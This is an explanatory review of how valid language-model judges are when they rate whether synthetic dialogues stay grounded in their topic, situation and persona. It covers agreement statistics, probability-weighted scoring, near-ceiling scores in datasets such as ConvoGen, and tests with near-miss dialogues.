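# The validity of language-model judges for rating whether generated dialogue follows its topic, situation and persona

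## What does a judge rate when it rates groundedness, and what would make the rating valid?

Synthetic dialogue is conversation that a language model writes. Developers use it to train chatbots and to test them against simulated customers, students or patients, mainly because real conversations are slow and expensive to collect. The model usually works from a source specification, which consists of a topic, a situation and one or more personas (short descriptions of the participants). When there are thousands of dialogues to check against their specifications, a second language model, the judge, often does the checking. It reads each dialogue alongside its specification and returns a score or a verdict on groundedness, the degree to which the dialogue reflects the specification and does not contradict it.

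The model that writes the dialogue, the generator, can produce both sides of the conversation in one go. Jandaghi, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Persona-based Conversational Dataset Generation with Large Language Models*, built 20,000 conversations this way by prompting a model with two user profiles and a few sample conversations. Two model-driven agents can also talk to each other turn by turn. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, did this with pairs such as a simulated patient and a counsellor. *ConvoGen* (Gody, Goudy and Tawfik, 2025) also uses agents, and has a model write the specification too.

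Researchers often use judges while producing the dialogues. Jandaghi and colleagues used a judging model to discard conversations that clashed with the profiles, and Abdulhai and colleagues used a judge's verdicts as a reward to further train the simulated speakers. A judge's mistakes can therefore affect both the dialogues and their reported scores.

### Three replies from Mara

Suppose a specification runs as follows. Mara is 58, a retired nurse, blunt and sparing with words. Her sister has missed a visit, and Mara phones her to plan their mother's birthday. The sister suggests lunch on Saturday. A generator might have Mara answer in any of these ways:

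| | Mara's reply | Mentions her nursing | Contradicts a stated fact | In character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | "Saturday. One o'clock. Turn up this time." | No | No | Yes |
| Contradiction | "Can't. I'm working on the ward Saturday." | Yes | Yes, she has retired | Yes |
| Near miss | "Oh, Saturday would be lovely! Don't give the visit another thought, I know how busy you get. Now I've retired from nursing I have all the time in the world, so do let me make the cake!" | Yes | No | No |

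A near miss is a fluent, plausible dialogue that subtly breaks its specification. This one gets every fact right but portrays the woman inaccurately.

Mention is the easiest of the three properties to count, but it is a poor guide to groundedness. Jandaghi and colleagues call a conversation persona-based when a reader could infer at least one attribute of each speaker from it. For example, a remark about dropping a son at school reveals that the speaker is a parent. But the grounded reply leaves out nursing, as is natural when Mara's sister already knows what she did for a living. A scorer that rewarded mentions would rank the near miss above it. Even self-introductions omit many attributes. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight models introduce themselves in character. A keyword search for five attributes, such as age and country, found each attribute, on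 average, in 38% to 69% of the texts, depending on the model.

To test for contradiction, one can pair each utterance with each sentence of the persona. *Dialogue Natural Language Inference* (2018) treats this as a sorting task with three labels: the utterance entails the persona sentence, contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. Mara's Saturday shift contradicts her retirement, and her "One o'clock" is neutral. Jandaghi and colleagues use a softer criterion, which they call faithfulness. A dialogue $D$ is faithful if, for every attribute $\pi$ in either speaker's profile,

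$$P_M(\pi \mid D) \ge P_M(\pi),$$

where $M$ is some model that estimates how likely the speaker is to have the attribute. Reading the dialogue must never make an attribute less likely than it was beforehand. Their example is a professed vegetarian who loves steak.

This criterion should also catch the near miss, because the dialogue's warmth makes "blunt" less likely, but only if $M$ detects the tone. A vague dialogue can also satisfy the criterion easily. For example, two sisters who discuss only the weather contradict nothing, even though they never plan the birthday.

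In *Do LLMs Understand Personality?*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) use the term persona fidelity for behaviour in character, meaning whether the speaker consistently behaves with the psychology and style of the target persona. They stress that a reply can state the persona's facts correctly and still be out of character. They break behaviour into task framing, interpersonal stance and linguistic style, and label each as aligned, indeterminate or opposed. In the grounded reply, Mara wants to set a time, holds the missed visit against her sister and speaks in fragments. In the near miss, she smooths things over, reassures her sister and talks at length. The near miss fails on all three components, so it is fairly easy to classify. A reply in which Mara was curt but forgiving would be harder.

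Judging a whole dialogue also requires a rule for combining the ratings of individual lines. Abdulhai and colleagues have a judge answer yes or no for each of a speaker's lines and take the average. If Mara speaks twenty lines and one contradicts the specification by mentioning her Saturday shift, she scores 95%. The average doesn't settle whether one flat contradiction is enough to make the dialogue ungrounded. Abdulhai and colleagues also score two failures that a line-by-line check against the persona can miss. A speaker may contradict her own earlier lines on a point the specification never covered, such as who is bringing the cake. She may also drift from her persona without any single line being an overt contradiction, as when a socially anxious patient begins to enthuse about large gatherings.

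### Groundedness is not fluency, truth or realism

The near miss is arguably the most fluent of Mara's replies, which matters because fluency can affect a judge's ratings of other qualities. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that judges often conflate criteria such as fluency and relevance. Li and colleagues warn specifically of judges that overrate fluent replies that are out of character.

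Groundedness is also separate from truth. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) instructs raters to judge whether a system's answer accurately represents a source document, and to ignore whether the document itself is correct. A judge of groundedness should likewise ignore whether the specification is true. If the specification has Mara training at a hospital that never existed, a grounded dialogue keeps the hospital.

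Conversely, a line can be true in the story and still break the specification. Suppose the specification adds that the sister missed the visit because she had lost her job, and that she has told nobody. If Mara opens with "Sorry about the job", she has used a fact she could not know. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, measured how often this happens. Each of 480 scenes hid a fact from a character, and a twin scene changed only that fact. Zhang counted replies that named the scene's own fact and subtracted those that named the twin's, to cancel out lucky guesses. Across 11 open-weight models (models anyone can download), characters used facts spoken in a language they did not understand 67 percentage points more often than guessing would explain, and facts spoken out of their earshot 72 points more often. Five of six proprietary models rarely did so,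 although changes to the input format raised the rate for two of the six to 13 and 21 points.

Zhang tested speakers, not judges. But a judge that reads the full specification could make the same error, because the lost job in the dialogue matches the one in the specification.

Realism is the easiest of these to confuse with groundedness. In *Personas Are Not People*, Harry and Feng (2026) distinguish persona adherence, which is whether a simulated person acts as the profile describes, from whether real people act that way. They cite MatrAIx, a collection of 8.3 billion persona records with a 91.5% adherence rate, but that rate is not evidence for or against realism. They object to fixed personas because people vary more from one situation to the next than they vary from each other. A real Mara might be curt with her sister and patient with a frightened neighbour, but a simulated Mara who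 is blunt with everyone would adhere better to her profile.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 model simulators with 451 people who played customers in 165 customer-service tasks. On a 0-to-100 index of resemblance to real users, people scored 92.7 and the best simulator scored 76.0. The simulated customers were too cooperative and too similar to one another, and they gave all their information at the start. When an agent made errors, they changed their approach without objecting, whereas people pushed back. A simulator can do all of this while pursuing exactly the goal in its instructions.

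Rating dialogues one at a time can also miss problems in the collection as a whole. Liu, Khaziev and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Individual Personas*, point out that a generator may fit each dialogue to its persona and still produce too many exploratory users and too few brief, task-minded ones. They add that an over-polished collection can get higher quality scores than real conversations while becoming less like them, so they look for judge scores close to those of real conversations.

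There is some evidence that adherence and realism conflict. Xiao and colleagues gave models 1,144 personas with low, neutral or high levels of personality traits and had them fill in a standard questionnaire. Every model whose answers closely tracked the assigned levels (a rank correlation above 0.9) separated its "high" and "low" personas by more than six standard deviations. Psychologists call a difference of two standard deviations huge. The study used questionnaires rather than dialogues, so it is only a warning that a high fidelity score may conceal a lack of realism.

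### How a judge gives its verdict

*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) sorts most judging prompts into scores, yes-or-no questions and comparisons of two texts, with multiple choice less common. For Mara, a scoring prompt would ask how well the dialogue reflects her persona from 1 to 5. A yes-or-no prompt would ask about a specific criterion, such as whether any line conflicts with her being retired. A comparison prompt would show the grounded reply and the near miss and ask which fits her better.

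Comparisons, scores and yes-or-no answers are not interchangeable. A comparison can rank two dialogues correctly even when both are bad. A score of 4 means little until someone sets a passing score, and that choice determines how many dialogues pass. A yes-or-no question gives a pass or fail directly, but only on the criterion in the prompt. The near miss passes the question about retirement, as it should, because that question covers only retirement.

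Even an excellent judge gives invalid ratings if it is asked the wrong question. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) documents a case from a system of cooperating agents. The researchers wanted to count falsehoods that an agent asserted, but the judge's question captured any statement incompatible with the facts, including an agent's report of a teammate's mistake. The problem recurred with labels from three capable judges under the same scoring. The same error could occur if Mara snapped, "You told Mum I still work nights," because the sentence contains a claim that contradicts the specification, even though Mara is objecting to that claim.

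### Reliability and validity

A judge is reliable if it gives the same answer when it rates the same dialogue again, and valid if its answer reflects what it is supposed to measure. Chehbouni and colleagues, drawing on measurement theory from the social sciences, link each property to a kind of error. Random error reduces reliability by making repeated ratings vary. Systematic error reduces validity by shifting ratings in the same direction each time, so repeating the rating does not reveal it.

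Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) point out in *Reliability without Validity* that a judge that always picks whichever text comes first is perfectly repeatable, even though it never compares the texts. Two of the 21 judges they tested, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed a milder form of this bias. Both had repeatability of at least 0.95, but their choices leaned towards one position by 19 and 12.5 percentage points from an even split, respectively.

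In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) give a testable definition of validity. A valid judge keeps its verdict when an edit leaves the relevant property alone, and changes it when an edit alters that property. They argue that most earlier work checked only whether verdicts stay the same, a test that a judge could pass by always giving the same verdict. They tried both kinds of edit on seven judges, using scientific claims that did or did not go beyond their evidence, and had people decide which edits mattered. The judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of the edits that should not have affected it, but changed it on only 31.9% of the edits that should have.

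Claims about experiments are very different from phone calls between sisters, so the figure may not apply here, but the design does. Rewording Mara's grounded reply without softening it should not change the verdict, and turning it into the near miss should reverse the verdict. A judge that passes both versions every time is reliable but useless for rating groundedness.

### Sensitivity, specificity and kappa

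When verdicts are pass or fail, two rates describe a judge's errors. Sensitivity is the share of truly grounded dialogues that the judge passes. Specificity is the share of truly ungrounded dialogues that it fails. The truth has to come from somewhere, usually from a rater, meaning a human who rates the same dialogues, or from dialogues that researchers broke on purpose. Suppose a judge and a rater both go through 100 dialogues:

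| | Rater passes | Rater fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 91 | 4 | 95 |
| Judge fails | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 95 | 5 | 100 |

They agree on 92 of the 100, which sounds excellent. But both pass nearly everything, and two people who each passed 95% of dialogues at random would agree most of the time as well. They would both pass with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025 and both fail with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, so chance alone yields 90.5% agreement. Cohen's kappa is the agreement that remains after subtracting chance, as a share of the most that could remain:

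$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.92 - 0.905}{1 - 0.905} \approx 0.16,$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

If the rater is right, the judge passed 91 of the 95 good dialogues, a sensitivity of about 96%, but it also passed four of the five bad ones, a specificity of 20%. A judge that passed every dialogue would have agreed with the rater 95% of the time, three percentage points more than this judge, with a kappa of 0.

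A weakness of kappa is that it depends on the mix of cases. A judge with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity gets a kappa of 0.80 on a set that is half grounded and half ungrounded, but about 0.43 on a set where 95% of dialogues are grounded, even though its raw agreement is 90% on both. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of rule-breaking by coding agents, Gemini-3-Flash as judge reached a kappa of 0.85 against human annotators on one type of violation and fell just below zero on two others. The paper attributes the drop largely to how rare those violations were.

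Some statisticians conclude that kappa is unsuitable when most items fall into one category. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, had three evaluators classify 57 clinical trials and found 84% agreement on one feature with a kappa of 0.04. They recommend Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and was 0.88 for that feature. For the 100 dialogues above, AC1 would be about 0.91. AC1 may fairly summarize how often two raters agree, but it's more misleading than kappa for a judge meant to catch ungrounded dialogues, because it is high even when the judge misses four in five of them.

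Sensitivity and specificity avoid much of this because each is calculated from only one kind of dialogue. They are also needed to correct a judge's raw pass rate for its errors. Estimating them well requires enough dialogues of each kind. The 20% in the example comes from five dialogues, and it would have been 40% if the judge had caught one more.

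## What does a near-perfect groundedness score show?

Gody and colleagues, who built ConvoGen at Microsoft, report average scores from their judge, all close to the maximum, and conclude that the conversations are well grounded. They don't report the judge's sensitivity or specificity, but their paper describes the procedure in enough detail to work out how far the averages support that conclusion.

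### How ConvoGen makes and rates a conversation

GPT-4o writes the specification. It invents two to five people and gives each a name, qualities such as "friendly", a lifestyle, a speech style, and memories of recent and distant events. It then decides how they are related, what situation brings them together, what they will discuss and how the conversation opens. In a second version, GPT-4o receives ready-made personas and supplies only the relations, situation, topic and opening.

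Each persona then goes into the instructions of a separate agent. The agents talk in a group chat, which starts with a message containing the situation, relations, topic and opening. A manager program picks each next speaker until the conversation reaches its maximum number of turns. Most experiments produced about 500 conversations. Two larger experiments reused personas from PERSONA-CHAT, an older dataset in which crowd workers talked in character.

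The judge is GPT-4o mini, a smaller model than GPT-4o from the same maker, OpenAI. It rates nine aspects of each conversation when GPT-4o invented the personas, and four when the personas were ready-made. These are the lowest and highest averages across the sets of conversations, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Aspect | Invented personas (4 sets) | Ready-made personas (6 sets) |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | 4.96–4.98 | 4.81–4.95 |
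| Situation | 4.86–4.96 | 4.63–4.78 |
| Persona as a whole | not asked | 4.52–4.90 |
| Qualities | 4.85–4.90 | not asked |
| Speech style | 4.96–4.98 | not asked |
| Age | 4.76–4.85 | not asked |
| Lifestyle | 4.79–4.89 | not asked |
| Memory | 4.17–4.38 | not asked |
| Relations | 4.81–4.89 | not asked |
| Overall | 4.99–5.00 | 4.84–4.97 |

### Where the decimals come from

For each aspect, the judge answers two questions. It first explains why it considers the conversation grounded in that aspect. Then, with that explanation included in its prompt, it gives a score from 1 to 5. The final score is the average of the possible scores, weighted by the judge's probability of giving each one.

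This weighting comes from G-Eval, a judging method that Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) introduced in *G-EVAL*. They had noticed that judges tend to give the same digit again and again, and that they answer in whole numbers even when the prompt asks for decimals. Many texts therefore tie. But a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), including each digit, and those probabilities can separate texts that would otherwise tie. If $p(s)$ is the probability of score $s$, then

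$$\text{score} = \sum_{s=1}^{5} s \cdot p(s).$$

Suppose the judge assigns a probability of 0.90 to 5, 0.08 to 4 and 0.02 to 3. The score is 5 × 0.90 + 4 × 0.08 + 3 × 0.02 = 4.88. Taking only the most likely digit would give 5, the same score as a conversation where the judge assigned 0.99 to 5.

The ConvoGen paper describes the weights as log probabilities, the form in which models usually return them. Taken literally, this can't be right. The natural logarithms of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 are about −0.11, −2.53 and −3.91, and weighting the three scores by those numbers gives roughly −22. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes out the missing step, which is to turn each log probability $\ell_s$ back into a probability and make the results add up to 1:

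$$p(s) = \frac{e^{\ell_s}}{\sum_{s'=1}^{5} e^{\ell_{s'}}}.$$

All of ConvoGen's published averages lie between 4 and 5, so Gody and colleagues presumably did this and described it loosely.

Researchers still use the method. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), GPT-4o rates answers from 0 to 100. If it assigns a 60% probability to a rating of 30 and a 40% probability to a rating of 40, the score is 34.

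Weighting makes scores somewhat more accurate. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested judges on pairs of answers for which the better one was already labelled. In 92 of 120 comparisons, judges picked the better answer more accurately with weighted averages than with the most likely scores. But the gain can be small. When Liu and colleagues tested G-Eval with GPT-4 on news summaries, weighting raised the average rank correlation with human ratings from 0.502 to 0.514.

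It probably adds even less in ConvoGen, because the judge writes an explanation before it gives a score. Wang and colleagues found that an explanation concentrates the probabilities on fewer scores. When GPT-4o rated answers one at a time, explaining first reduced the typical spread of its possible scores from 0.103 to 0.039 of the scale's length, or from about 0.41 to 0.16 points on a scale from 1 to 5. In any case, the decimals only measure how strongly the judge favours a score, and a judge can assign a probability of 0.99 to a score of 5 and still be wrong.

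### A question that assumes its answer

ConvoGen first asks the judge to explain why the conversation is grounded, which presumes that it is. Gody and colleagues included this step to give the judge a richer understanding of the context before it scored. But suppose the judge has to explain why the near miss, in which Mara gushes about Saturday and offers to make the cake, reflects her speech style. It could write that she speaks warmly and informally, as people do with their sisters. The question doesn't prompt it to mention that the specification describes her as blunt and sparing with words. A language model predicts each token from the text before it, so a paragraph of reasons why the conversation is grounded should make a score of 5 more likely.

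*FramingQA* (2026) is a benchmark for this kind of effect. Each question names either the correct answer or a wrong one. The paper cites earlier evidence that models tend to base their answers on a user's assumptions without examining them.

G-Eval's prompts were more neutral. For news summaries, Liu and colleagues instructed the judge to read the article, compare the summary with it, check whether the summary covered the main points in a clear order, and assign a score. They also compared the judge's scores with human ratings. On replies in conversations that drew on supplied knowledge, GPT-4's groundedness scores had a rank correlation of 0.55 with people's. That modest correlation can't be assumed to hold for ConvoGen's scores, because the judge, the material and the question are all different.

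Whether asking a judge to explain its ratings makes them more accurate seems to depend on the model and the task. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Using Large Language Models for Automatic Evaluation*, found that ChatGPT's ratings consistently correlated better with human ones when it explained them. Wang and colleagues found that, with weighted averages, judges scored more accurately without an explanation in 30 of 40 tests. But the judges in both studies were explaining verdicts that they were free to choose. A fairer question about Mara would be, "What in this conversation fits her way of speaking, and what conflicts with it?" Gody and colleagues didn't try a neutral wording, so nobody knows whether theirs raised the scores, or by how much.

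### What lies behind the averages

An average very close to 5 limits how many conversations the judge can have marked down. One set of 502 conversations had an overall score of 5.00. Before rounding, that average must have been at least 4.995, so the 502 scores together fell at most 2.51 points short of the maximum. No more than two conversations can have scored 4 or lower.

A near-perfect score could mean that almost all the conversations were excellent. It could also mean that the judge gives a 5 to anything plausible, or that it overrates text from a related model. The specifications came from GPT-4o, but the paper doesn't name the model behind the agents. Gody and colleagues would have needed conversations that did not fit their specifications to tell these possibilities apart. They could easily have made them by pairing conversations with the wrong specifications, but they report no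 such test and no human labels, so their data can't be used to estimate the judge's specificity.

Lower averages are harder to interpret because the paper doesn't report how the scores were distributed. In one set of 500 conversations, memory averaged 4.17, for a total of 415 points below the maximum. This could mean that 415 conversations scored 4 and the rest scored 5, or that about 100 conversations, a fifth of the set, failed completely with a score of 1 and nearly all the others scored 5.

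In all ten sets, the overall score is higher than the score for every separate aspect, so it can't be a weighted average of them. The judge may have rated something looser, such as whether this is recognisably the conversation that the specification describes. That would be reasonable, but it means the overall score doesn't summarise the aspects, and a reader who saw only the 5.00 would not know that memory had scored much lower.

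The speech-style scores give another reason for caution, because they hardly changed when turns became much shorter. In the first two sets with invented personas, speakers averaged 54 and 66 words per turn, compared with 12 to 14 in three datasets of human conversation. Gody and colleagues found this too chatty and told the agents to keep each reply under 30 tokens, which reduced the average to about 23 words. The speech-style score was 4.97 in both of the wordier sets, and 4.98 and 4.96 in the shorter ones. A groundedness judge should ignore wordiness that only makes a conversation less realistic, but every specification included a speech style, and 60-word turns don't fit a character who is sparing with words. Each set had its own specifications, so this isn't a controlled comparison, and there may have been few terse characters in any of them.

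There are still good reasons to expect high scores. Each agent had its persona in its instructions throughout, and the topic and opening came straight from the specification. The conversations were also short, averaging between six and ten turns. Few of them probably strayed from their topic, so a topic score of 4.97 is believable even from a weak judge.

The lower memory scores also show that the judge could give a score below 5 despite the leading question. It's less clear what it was penalising. GPT-4o's instructions let it base the situation on one person's memories or on something generic, so there was no reason for many of the memories to come up. If the judge took points off when they didn't, it was counting mentions, and it would also have penalised Mara for not bringing up her nursing career.

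### Newer datasets and newer judges

GPT-4o mini is an old model by now, but newer judges also give scores near the ceiling. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, had GPT-5 play users who ask a chatbot for advice, producing 1,000 dialogues about careers and 1,000 about investment. Each simulated user had the age, education, occupation and other details of a real survey respondent. GPT-4.1 judged all the dialogues. The researchers then recruited people to rate a random 50 on each topic, with four raters per dialogue. The average scores out of 5 were:

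| Criterion | Careers, judge | Careers, people | Investment, judge | Investment, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the profile | 4.99 | 4.50 | 4.98 | 3.79 |
| Correctness | 4.99 | 4.44 | 4.98 | 3.52 |
| Relevance to the topic | 5.00 | 4.12 | 5.00 | 3.84 |
| Diversity | 4.19 | 3.04 | 4.31 | 3.48 |
| Naturalness | 4.05 | 4.50 | 3.91 | 3.47 |

Correctness is the closest of these to groundedness, since it measures whether the dialogue is consistent with the profile and free of contradictions. The judge gave the two topics practically the same correctness score, while people rated the investment dialogues almost a full point lower than the career dialogues. The judge's scores were not always higher than people's, though, as it rated the career dialogues less natural than people did.

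A dialogue scores higher on coverage when it mentions more of the user's profile. In the paper's sample dialogue, the user begins, "I'm 57, working a clerical job in Serbia", and states his level of schooling in the same sentence. This covers the profile very well, but few people would introduce themselves to a chatbot that way.

The human ratings aren't a firm standard either. Zhong and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance but can handle more than two raters. For correctness it was −0.07 on careers and −0.15 on investment, so the raters agreed no better than chance about which dialogues were more correct. Their averages may still be informative, but with only four raters per batch of 25 dialogues, one or two harsh raters could account for some of the gap between topics. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the quality is acceptable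 overall and that the judge may have overestimated the investment dialogues. They call the judge's near-perfect scores a consistency check, not an independent guarantee of quality.

Near-perfect scores can also hide differences between generators. In *ConVAWG*, Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026) generated chats in which abuse of women and girls unfolds over months, for use in research on detecting it. They used four judges to compare their system with eight others. Of the 171,155 ratings, 57.5% were a 5 and 31.8% were a 4. They also published the full distribution of ratings, because averages this high compress the differences between systems.

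Scenario realism, one of their criteria, is a form of groundedness because it measures how well the dialogues match the scenario summary. The GPT-5.2 judge gave their system exactly 4 on this criterion in all 50 scenarios. A constant score can't show which scenarios came out better, even if the average looks respectable.

Lyu and colleagues also had people rate some of the systems on ten scenarios. The comparison here is between their full system, which plans events before writing dialogue with GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.2 writing everything directly:

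| Criterion | Full system, judges | Direct, judges | Full system, people | Direct, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario realism | 4.53 | 4.83 | 4.50 | 4.30 |
| Crime fidelity | 4.99 | 5.00 | 4.75 | 3.80 |

The judges preferred the direct dialogues on scenario realism and people preferred the full system, but a gap of 0.2 across ten scenarios is small. The disagreement was larger on crime fidelity, which is whether the dialogue follows the typical patterns of such crimes. The judges gave both systems practically perfect scores, while people scored them almost a point apart. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to the judges' leniency towards short dialogues that closely restate the scenario. If they are right, a dialogue that repeats its specification is likely to get a near-perfect score.

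### Scores after filtering

An average can also be high because the worst dialogues have been removed. *DuplexDrama* (Guo, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a collection of spoken dialogues with interruptions and background sounds. DeepSeek-V4.1-Pro wrote the personas and scenarios, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the scripts. Both models then judged how well the scripts matched their settings. DeepSeek's scores averaged 4.43 out of 5, and Gemini's scores for its own scripts averaged 4.16.

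These are averages after filtering. The paper doesn't report the averages before filtering or the number of discarded dialogues, and it has no human ratings. The only cut-off it states is for whether a speaker's synthetic voice stays the same, so it's unclear how much the filtering raised the script scores.

Filtering dialogues by the judge's own scores can raise the average considerably. Suppose a judge gives 60 dialogues a 5, 20 dialogues a 4 and 20 dialogues a 2. The average is 4.2. Discarding the 2s raises it to 4.75, although no dialogue has improved. The higher figure fairly describes how the judge rates the released collection, but it overstates how well the generator follows specifications. It is also weak evidence that the released dialogues are sound, because any bad dialogue that the judge mistook for a good one is still there.

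Filtering can improve data, and a second judge and human raters can help show whether it has. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Patient Personas and Clinical Workflows*, simulated conversations in which a doctor questions a patient with suspected heart disease. A small judging model, GLM-4-9B, selected dialogues that scored below the average for real consultations. The system then revised their faulty lines, keeping a revision only if the score rose. People and a different judge, DeepSeek-V2, compared the results with a version that skipped the quality checks and revisions. On a 10-point scale, people rated the checked version 0.22 to 0.64 points higher, depending on the criterion, and DeepSeek-V2 rated it 0.14 to 0.70 points higher. The improvement was therefore not just an artefact of GLM-4-9B's scoring.

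In the same study, the simulated doctor was supposed to cover a set list of medical questions in a sensible order. When a single agent replaced the separate doctor and patient, DeepSeek-V2 gave the dialogues an average of 8.84 out of 10 for following this procedure, but people gave them only 6.28. In the other 23 comparisons, which covered six versions of the system and four criteria, the two averages were within half a point of each other.

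## Can judges tell a matching dialogue from a near miss?

Human ratings are an unreliable standard when raters disagree as much as they did about the investment dialogues. Another way to test a judge is to give it cases with known answers. A researcher takes a dialogue that fits its specification, changes either the dialogue or the specification so that they no longer match, and checks whether the judge's score drops.

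The result depends heavily on how subtle the mismatch is. Almost any judge would notice if Mara's phone call were paired with a specification about two strangers at an airport, but the same judge might still pass the near miss in which she gushes about Saturday.

### Replies that fit a different personality

In *Do LLMs Understand Personality?*, Li and colleagues built an easy and a hard version of such a test. They used short exchanges in which each reply expresses a high or low level of one of the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Each correct case consists of a profile, such as "high agreeableness", a line of dialogue and a reply that fits the profile.

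In the easy test, each correct case has one wrong counterpart with the same dialogue but the opposite profile. For example, a warm reply paired with "high agreeableness" in the correct case is paired with "low agreeableness" in the wrong one.

In the hard test, each correct case is paired with two wrong ones. One keeps the reply but changes the profile to a different trait, and the other keeps the profile but uses a reply that expresses a different trait in the same scene. In one example, a friend congratulates Eesha on finishing her book and asks how it feels. Eesha is supposed to be highly agreeable, and in the correct reply she thanks the friend for their kindness and support. In the wrong reply, which expresses high extraversion, she also thanks the friend but then says she is taking them out for dinner and drinks.

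The judge scores every case separately from 1 to 5. Li and colleagues then summarise the scores in several ways. The strictest is group accuracy, the share of groups in which the correct case scores higher than every wrong one. A pairwise measure is more forgiving. It compares the correct case with each wrong case in its group, and gives 1 point if the correct case scores higher, half a point for a tie and nothing if it scores lower. A third measure, AUC, awards points in the same way but compares each correct case with every wrong case in the whole test. These were the results, in percent:

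| | Easy, group accuracy | Easy, pairwise | Hard, group accuracy | Hard, pairwise | Hard, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, single score | 97.0 | 98.5 | 44.6 | 78.9 | 78.0 |
| Qwen2.5, single score | 77.8 | 85.9 | 36.5 | 71.7 | 68.6 |
| Qwen2.5, PRISM | 97.6 | 97.6 | 68.2 | 80.9 | 76.0 |
| People | 98.0 | 99.6 | 75.0 | 90.5 | 87.8 |

PRISM is Li and colleagues' own method. The human figures come from three graduate students who rated a sample of 50 groups from each test, whereas the judges rated about 1,000.

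GPT-5.4's group accuracy falls from 97.0% on the test with reversed personalities to 44.6% on the other test. A developer who ran only the first test would conclude that the model was almost perfect. Any test that pairs dialogues with wrong specifications at random carries the same risk, since most random mismatches are even easier to spot than a reversed trait.

### How many of the failures are ties?

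Whole-number scores often tie, and group accuracy counts a tie as a failure. The published figures are enough to roughly estimate how much this matters.

In the easy test, each group has only one pair, so the two measures differ only in how they treat ties. GPT-5.4's pairwise score, which gives half credit for ties, is 1.5 points higher than its group accuracy, so 3.0% of the pairs must have been ties. It ranked the other 97.0% correctly, so it never gave the wrong profile the higher score.

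In the hard test, a group has two pairs. If the correct case loses to one of the wrong ones, the group's pairwise score is at most 0.5, because the correct case can still win the other comparison. If the group fails only because of ties, its pairwise score can reach 0.75. Let $t$ be the share of groups that fail only because of ties. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 0.446 of the groups and failed on 0.554, so its pairwise score of 0.789 requires

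$$0.446 + 0.75t + 0.5(0.554 - t) \ge 0.789,$$

which gives $t \ge 0.264$. At least 26% of all the groups, or almost half of GPT-5.4's failures, involved no wrong case with a higher score than the correct one.

How serious a tie is depends on how the scores are used. A researcher comparing two generators over thousands of dialogues can tolerate ties. But a developer who uses scores to decide which dialogues to keep needs the near miss to score below the passing mark and the grounded dialogue above it. If both get a 5, the developer keeps the near miss too. Li and colleagues found that judges giving a single score often rated wrong cases highly, so many of the ties were probably between two high scores.

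### Scoring task, stance and style separately

PRISM replaces the single score with three narrower questions, one each about task framing, interpersonal stance and linguistic style. For each question, the judge sees three descriptions of behaviour. One fits the persona, one is mixed or too vague to tell, and one doesn't fit. For a highly agreeable persona, the descriptions of stance are roughly "warm and accommodating", "flat or generic" and "blunt and hard-edged". PRISM shuffles their order to cancel out any preference the judge has for a position.

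The judge doesn't write a verdict. PRISM reads off the probability that the judge assigns to each description, rescales the three probabilities so that they add up to 1, and keeps the one for the description that fits. The final score is the average over the three questions:

$$S = \frac{1}{3}\left(e_{\text{task}} + e_{\text{stance}} + e_{\text{style}}\right).$$

Suppose Mara's near miss gets 0.30 for task framing, because she does discuss the birthday, 0.05 for stance and 0.04 for style, for an average score of 0.13. A curt reply in which she forgives her sister too readily might get 0.80, 0.30 and 0.90, for an average of 0.67, and the individual ratings would show that stance was the problem.

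With Qwen2.5 as the judge, PRISM's group accuracy on the hard test was 68.2%, compared with 44.6% for GPT-5.4. Li and colleagues conclude that the structured method is more reliable than asking a stronger model for a single score. But PRISM's scores are averages of probabilities, which almost never tie, and much of the difference disappears on measures that give ties half credit. PRISM leads by only 2 points on the pairwise measure, and GPT-5.4 leads by 2 points on AUC. GPT-5.4 also did slightly better on a third test, which used descriptions of characters such as Pinocchio instead of single traits, with a pairwise score of 92.5% against PRISM's 91.1%.

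Weighting GPT-5.4's possible scores by their probabilities, as G-Eval does, might have broken many of its ties, but Li and colleagues don't report testing this. When they asked GPT-5.4 to consider task, stance and style before giving its single score, its group accuracy on the hard test rose only to 46.6%.

The better argument for PRISM is that it raises the same judge's score. On the hard test, it raised Qwen2.5's pairwise score from 71.7% to 80.9%, Llama 3.1's from 58.3% to 75.9%, and Mistral's from 57.5% to 71.7%. Ties can't explain these gains, since breaking them at random would leave the pairwise score unchanged on average.

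It's less clear which part of the method explains its results. PRISM divides the persona into components, describes what each would look like for that persona, and uses probabilities instead of whole numbers. With any one component alone, Qwen2.5 had a pairwise score of 77% to 79% on the hard test, so adding the other two helped little. In a few cases, a single component did better than the average of all three. A specific question and a finer scale may therefore matter more than covering every aspect of behaviour.

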